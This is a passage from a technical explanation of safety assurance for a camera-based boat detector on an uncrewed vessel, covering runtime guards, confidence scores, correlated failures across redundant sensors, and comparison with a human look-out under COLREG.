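If the developer tests the software in service on unfamiliar boats and checks the assumptions about traffic, a pass is good evidence that the system will detect similar boats at about the stated rate in similar conditions. It is much weaker evidence about factors and craft that nobody has considered.

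### Monitors and narrower claims

One response is to add monitors that detect when a premise fails. Bloomfield and colleagues describe conventionally programmed guards that supervise a learned sensor and trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping. An environment guard checks the surroundings, for example the visibility. A health guard checks for signs that the network's output is unreliable. A behaviour guard checks the output against fixed rules and might reject a report that a boat has moved 100 m between two images.

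A health guard can measure how stable an answer is by finding the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, changing them at random many times and counting how often the answer stays the same. If 95 of 100 altered copies still produce "boat", the confidence is 0.95. This works with almost any model, including one that changes with each update. But altered copies of an unfamiliar input may all produce the same wrong answer, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using this method alone.

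Another method trains the network to produce a confidence value c along with its prediction P. During training, the software scores the network on a mixture of its prediction and the true answer T:

c × P + (1 − c) × T

If the network gives 0.3 for a boat that is there (T = 1), with a confidence c of 0.4, the software scores it as if it had predicted 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72. A penalty for low confidence keeps c from falling to zero on every image. The value of c can reveal inputs unlike the training data, but it isn't a probability, so the developer has to find a suitable alarm threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

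Out-of-distribution detection, which covers methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, is better suited to the dirty lens than to the hydrofoil. Salt changes the whole image. An open boat seen bow-on at 810 m fills about 34 of the 8.3 million pixels in a 3,840 by 2,160 image, so an unusual boat will hardly change a score computed for the whole image. A guard that checks only the detector's boxes can't find a boat the detector missed. Guards also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of images does so 360 times an hour, and a boat that slowed down each time would make little progress. Guards can also make detection worse, as SMIRK's safety cage did when it rejected the pedestrian in work clothes.

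Narrowing the claim can work better where the owner controls the water. On a reservoir with forty registered boats, the developer could test all forty and require the site manager to report any new one. Whether the system encounters an untested boat then depends on how well that rule is enforced at the gate. Nobody can enforce such a rule on an open coast, and the uncrewed boat would have no way to detect when a claim limited to "boats like those tested" had stopped applying.

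### When five sensors fail together

Additional sensors can catch boats that the camera misses. The figure of 99.1% that Bloomfield and colleagues give for the majority verdict of five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, is the sum of the chances that all five, exactly four or exactly three are right:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

The error rate thus falls from 10% to 0.9%. Now suppose that in some encounters all five sensors fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each sensor is still right 90% of the time overall:

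| Encounters in which all five fail together | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 98.4% |
| 2% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

When the sensors share failures in 5% of encounters, the majority is wrong six times as often as it would be if they failed independently, and the system just misses the 95% requirement. Testing each sensor separately can't distinguish these rows, because every sensor scores 90% in all of them.

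Whether the system can detect a shared failure also depends on its cause. Bloomfield and colleagues expect errors caused by rain to differ between sensors, so that the disagreement gives a warning. But if a type of object is absent from the training data, all the sensors may consistently miss it. For example, five cameras whose networks were trained on the same images could all miss a grey inflatable ahead, leaving no disagreement to signal the error.

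Radar is a better complement to a camera because it doesn't depend on visible light or on pictures of boats. The developer should still measure how often the two fail together. If each misses 5% of boats, a trial of 1,086 encounters should contain about three joint misses when the failures are independent and about 54 when both always miss the same boats. The trial planned for the camera can therefore provide this evidence with little extra work, if the radar runs and someone records its results. The result applies only to the boats and conditions in the trial, so it doesn't rule out a shared failure with a new craft.

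### Human performance as the standard

The look-out duty in COLREG assumes a human look-out, so a developer might claim that the system detects whatever a competent one would. That claim would cover the hydrofoil without listing it, and the developer would not need to define every kind of vessel, which may be impossible.

Hu and colleagues applied a similar idea to image classifiers in their experiment on recognising cars in altered photographs. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, then a pattern of visual noise, and had to answer "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers.

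People's answers produced a requirement for consistency as well as the requirement that accuracy must not drop under image changes people tolerate. A classifier's predictions must stay as consistent as they are under the slightest changes. For frost, the consistency requirement covers visual changes of up to 0.91, while the accuracy requirement covers changes of up to 0.84. Testing consistency doesn't require correct labels, so a developer could run the test on unlabelled images from the boat.

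None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. The widely used ResNet50, for example, scored 99.57% on the original images and 99.07% on frosted ones. The test was stricter for classifiers than for people. An alteration counted as tolerable for people unless their performance dropped significantly in the experiment, but a classifier passed only if there was evidence that its accuracy hadn't dropped at all. A classifier whose accuracy was unchanged would usually fail this test.

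The numbers don't apply to detecting a boat. Hu and colleagues tested only the classification of whole photographs, with one artificial alteration at a time. When they repeated the experiment with very small images, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a developer would need new human data for pictures of the sea. A look-out also has to search for the boat, but has much longer than a fifth of a second to do it.

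What the person looks at matters too. Someone who sees only the camera's picture will miss a boat behind a film of salt, just as the software does, so the system would appear as good as a human. A look-out on deck would see the boat. COLREG's duty concerns the second person, so the developer should put a look-out aboard during the sea trial, out of sight of the system's display, and record when each of them first reports the other boat. Invented results for 400 encounters might be:

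| | Look-out reports the boat by 810 m | Look-out does not |
|---|---|---|
| System confirms it by 810 m | 368 | 14 |
| System does not | 12 | 6 |

The system confirms 95.5% of the boats in time and the look-out reports 95.0%. With 95% confidence, the system is at most about 1.6 percentage points worse than this look-out. But the 12 boats that only the look-out reported could all be grey inflatables. In that case, the crews of grey inflatables would be less safe with the system, although it does slightly better overall.

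The result also depends on who keeps the look-out, so the developer could make the system look better by choosing a tired officer. Even matching an alert officer might not be enough, because the required rate depends on how many collisions the owner can accept. The comparison is most useful as an additional requirement. The system must still reach 95% for each colour, and the assessor must also investigate every boat that the look-out reported in time but the system didn't.
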